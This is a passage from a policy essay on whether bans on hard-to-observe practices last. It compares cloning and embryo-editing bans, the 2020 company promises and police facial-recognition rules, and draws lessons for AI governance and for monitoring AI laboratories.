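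Britain never had a ban, so its experience doesn't refute the claim about bans. It does limit the idea, suggested by events in Chicago and Detroit, that fear of a backlash restrains police even without a ban. British police face organised opposition too. In June digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter listing the minimum protections they wanted, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). But the government says its consultation found strong public support for the technology. Visibility restrains the police only if enough people object to what they see, or if a rule forbids the practice and somebody enforces it.

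### Cloned and edited children

The birth of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, made human cloning look possible, and many countries banned it within a few years. By 2020 about 75 countries, most of those with rules on the subject, also prohibited starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, though a few allowed exceptions. The United States has no federal law against either practice, but since 2015 Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of edited embryos.

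Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human being, even though bans on human cloning should be hard to police by the standards used for AI red lines. The work needs only a fertility laboratory, where outsiders can't tell it from ordinary treatment. A company called Clonaid said in 2002 that it had created a cloned child, but it never let independent scientists test the child.

The one proven breach of the rules on edited embryos took place in China. He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, edited embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. The project became public in November 2018, when a journalist found it in a Chinese trial registry and He announced the birth of twin girls. A third child was born later. Several American scientists outside the project had known of his plans, and at least one had known of the pregnancy for months, but none of them spoke out publicly.

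A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019. China's rules against pregnancies from gene-edited embryos carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. China made implanting an edited or cloned embryo a specific crime in 2021.

Few others have tried, partly because most people would gain little. Couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Cloning offers even fewer benefits and is dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys from fetal cells transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogates to get two live births.

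Professional norms also deter breaches, because a fertility doctor needs a licence and a scientist needs grants, colleagues and journals that will publish the work. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui within about a day of his announcement. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he is not known to have gone ahead.

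The third reason is that embryo editing produces a child whose genes can prove what was done. But an edited child looks like any other, so nobody would test the child's genes without a reason to suspect something. He Jiankui was exposed largely because he wanted recognition, and a scientist who breaks the rule for fame has to reveal the breach. An AI developer that uses a forbidden model to speed up its own research can benefit without telling anyone.

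The bans may also look more successful than they are, because some violations may stay secret. If half of all such projects came to light, one known case would suggest about two in total; if one in ten did, it would suggest about ten. Both numbers are tiny compared with the millions of children born through IVF, so "largely respected" still seems fair. But the temptation to edit embryos may be growing. In late 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, said it had raised almost $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

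### Three companies and the police

In June 2020, weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each promised to limit their sales of facial recognition. Nobody could force the companies to keep these promises, but outsiders could partly check whether they did, because police contracts in America are often public records.

IBM said it had stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed the use of such technology for mass surveillance. In 2023 it won a £54.7 million Home Office contract for a system to match fingerprints and faces for the British police and immigration service. IBM said this did not conflict with its promise, which had never covered every kind of face matching.

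Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its Rekognition software and in 2021 extended it indefinitely. The pause covers only comparing faces in criminal investigations, so police can still use the software for other things. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project to search images with Rekognition for items such as weapons.

Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law regulated the technology, and Congress has not passed one. In 2024 Microsoft extended the restriction by barring customers of its Azure OpenAI service from using it for facial recognition by or for American police. Microsoft did not mention federal agencies in its promise, and emails released in 2020 showed that it had earlier tried to sell the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration.

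Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is publicly known to have broken its promise to stay out of this part of the market, but neither gave up much by making it. Microsoft said it had no such sales to American police departments when it made the promise, and Amazon's best-known police customer was a sheriff's office in Oregon.

The promises stayed in place, but police who wanted facial recognition could still get it from other suppliers. Clearview AI said in 2023 that it had run almost a million searches for American police, and a year later it put the number at two million. The Japanese company NEC supplies the software used by London's police. The Washington Post found that several of the private network's cameras in New Orleans looked nearly identical to models made by Dahua, a Chinese company whose products Congress had barred federal agencies from buying.

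A promise by one supplier may last for years without reducing the practice it was meant to stop. Anthropic feared this outcome when it gave up its own promise to stop development, although for Amazon and Microsoft the loss was small enough to bear.

### Four rival explanations

Four factors besides observability might explain which rules last: how much a violator gains, how clearly the rule defines a breach, whether the victims are organised, and whether the enforcer is independent of the violator. The table compares the cases above and two earlier ones on these factors.

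| Rule | Can outsiders see a breach? | Gain from a breach | Clear definition? | Organised victims? | Independent enforcer? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning and embryo-editing bans | Rarely, unless someone announces it | Small for most | Yes | No | Usually: courts and licensing bodies | Largely kept |
| Company promises of 2020 | Partly, through contracts | Small | Yes, but narrow | Yes | No: each company judges itself | Kept in narrow terms; rivals supplied the police |
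| American city rules on police facial recognition | Partly, through records | Moderate | Often not | Yes | Rarely | Broken, with little penalty |
| European data protection orders against Clearview | Yes | Most of its business model | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with little reach abroad | Largely ignored |
| British requirement for a clear policy on live recognition | Yes | Small, since scanning can continue | Partly | Yes | Yes: the courts | Met by London's police, according to the High Court |

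The gain from a breach best matches whether a rule held. Violators had little to gain in the three rows where the rule held, and more in the two where it didn't. Observability is a worse match, since the rule whose breaches are hardest to see was largely kept and the one whose breaches are easiest to see was largely ignored. This fits the repeated game between two laboratories, where no amount of monitoring prevented a breach if the prize was large enough.

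That is weaker support than it looks, because it is easy to call a gain small once nobody has pursued it. A fair test would estimate the gain beforehand, for example from what buyers would pay for the forbidden product. The gain can also depend on the rule's other features. For example, embryo editing would be worth more to a clinic if parents could buy it openly and nobody risked prison.

A clear definition helps when it describes a single act. Britain's 2001 law against human cloning made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created in any way other than fertilisation. Nobody has to decide whether a doctor "used" a technology, as people did in the argument about New Orleans. Parliament passed the law within weeks of a court ruling that the existing rules did not cover cloned embryos. Members of the United Nations agreed that nobody should clone babies, but disagreed about whether to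 forbid cloned embryos for research as well, and in 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration.

A clear rule can still be permissive, though. London's hexagons define a hotspot fairly precisely but allow scanning across much of the city. For AI, the closest match to placing an embryo in a womb might be copying a model's weights to an outside computer or starting a training run, whereas "able to help someone make a weapon" doesn't identify a specific act.

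Organised victims seem to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a ban to last. The bans on edited and cloned children protect people who don't yet exist when the breach occurs and can't complain about it. In Britain, claimants with good lawyers and a national campaign have won clearer rules but have not stopped the growth of scanning. Victims probably matter more for finding breaches where no inspector is looking and for getting a rule passed, as the speed of Europe's ban on apps that undress people suggests.

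An independent enforcer matters most when the violator would gain from breaking the rule. Amazon and Microsoft had little to gain by breaking their promises, and kept them without such an enforcer. San Francisco's police broke a rule that their own city was supposed to enforce, whereas a Swedish regulator fined the Swedish police for using Clearview. An independent enforcer also needs power over the violator, and Clearview has left fines unpaid. Britain's planned watchdog may face a milder version of this problem, because it would have to persuade a court before it could stop a police force.

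The table has too few rows to separate five explanations. Even if each explanation were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and five rows cover at most five of them. The factors also influence one another. An authority is more likely to act when the public is watching, and victims organise more easily when they can see the harm, so some of the apparent effect of organised victims may be an indirect effect of observability.

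### Why the known bans are a biased sample

Legislators hear about harms that people can see, and they pass bans most easily where few voters or companies will object. They are therefore likely to ban a visible practice that most people hate, and that ban would probably last even if breaches became harder to see. As a result, visibility seems to matter more to whether a ban lasts than it actually does.

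Governments tend to ban hidden practices only after a scandal, or when hardly anyone wants to carry them out, as with cloning. They may never ban hidden practices worth billions, so the record leaves out the bans that would fail. Existing bans on hidden conduct therefore make such bans look more durable than they would be if governments applied them to the capabilities that AI companies most want.

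Undiscovered breaches also make hidden bans look more durable than they are. Suppose that violators break 30 out of 100 visible bans and 30 out of 100 hidden ones, and that outsiders discover 90% of the visible breaches and 20% of the hidden ones. The record would contain 27 broken visible bans and six broken hidden ones. A researcher who trusted it would conclude that hidden bans last much better, although both kinds fail equally often. Cloning is less prone to this error than most hidden conduct because researchers have a motive to announce a success, but the error could be very large for unreleased AI models.

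### Police forces don't race each other

Police also have different incentives from AI companies because they are funded by taxes and don't compete for customers. If San Francisco's police stop using facial recognition, Oakland's police won't hire away their staff or put them out of business. A force that obeys a ban may solve fewer crimes, but its loss doesn't grow because another force breaks the rule. In the repeated game, by contrast, a laboratory that holds back while its rival races gets the worst payoff.

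Police forces often help one another. Bedfordshire's police lent their facial recognition vans to Cambridgeshire's, according to Statewatch, and Leander's police ran searches for Austin's. An AI company, by contrast, is very unlikely to lend its best unreleased model to a competitor that has promised not to build one.

Whether a police ban survives or fails is weak evidence of how a similar ban would fare in a commercial race. City police are under little competitive pressure to break a ban, and officers who broke the American rules faced almost no penalty. Companies could be under strong pressure to break limits on the most capable AI models. Their punishment could be weak or strong depending on the law, and they can lose money, customers and access to a market.

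The companies that sell to the police do compete, so the 2020 promises to stop selling are a closer match for a commercial race. But the companies that stopped gave up only a minor product. None of these cases combines a valuable product, strong rivals and a binding rule, the combination that matters most for AI.

### A fairer comparison

To isolate the effect of observability, researchers would need to compare two rules that bind the same people and have the same enforcer, the same penalty and a similar gain from cheating, but differ in how easily outsiders can see breaches. They would also have to measure breaches of both rules in the same way, without relying on what the public happened to notice.

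British police come fairly close to meeting these conditions, because the same forces use live facial recognition on the street and search stored images in their offices. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited five forces and found more compliance in the live use than in the searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The auditors could examine both activities from the inside, and the difference they found is what the claim predicts.

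The result was not uniform. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that the regulator's audit of Essex found "reasonable" assurance for live recognition but "high" assurance for searches of stored images. Essex had paused its live scanning by the time of the audit, which may have affected the rating. The two activities also differ in ways other than visibility. Senior officers approve each live deployment in advance, whereas many detectives can run searches, and the main court cases have concerned live recognition. Some of those differences may exist because the public can see the live-scanning vans, but a comparison of five forces can't show how many.

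The audits also measured things like record-keeping and training, not whether officers ran forbidden searches. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the forces accepted all 107 of the regulator's recommendations at least in part. Accepting advice is much easier than giving up a tool that produces arrests.

An experiment could provide better evidence. The Home Office could choose police stations at random and tell their officers that an outside body would publish a log of every search of a stored image, with personal details removed. The other stations would have the same rules and penalties but no published log. After six months, auditors would examine a random sample of searches from both groups. If publication cut the share of improper searches from 10% to 5%, about 430 searches from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.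 In practice the study would need more searches, because officers at the same station tend to behave alike.

There are only about five leading AI laboratories, too few for a similar experiment on whole companies. Researchers could instead compare how well each company maintains a single safeguard before and after it releases a model. Suppose a law required the same monitoring for dangerous requests in both periods, with the same fine for switching it off. Customers and outside testers could notice some failures after release, but only staff and inspectors could notice them before. If inspectors with equal access to both periods found many more failures before release, and the monitoring cost about the same throughout, observability would be the most likely explanation. Companies would have to let inspectors in before release, which no current law requires.
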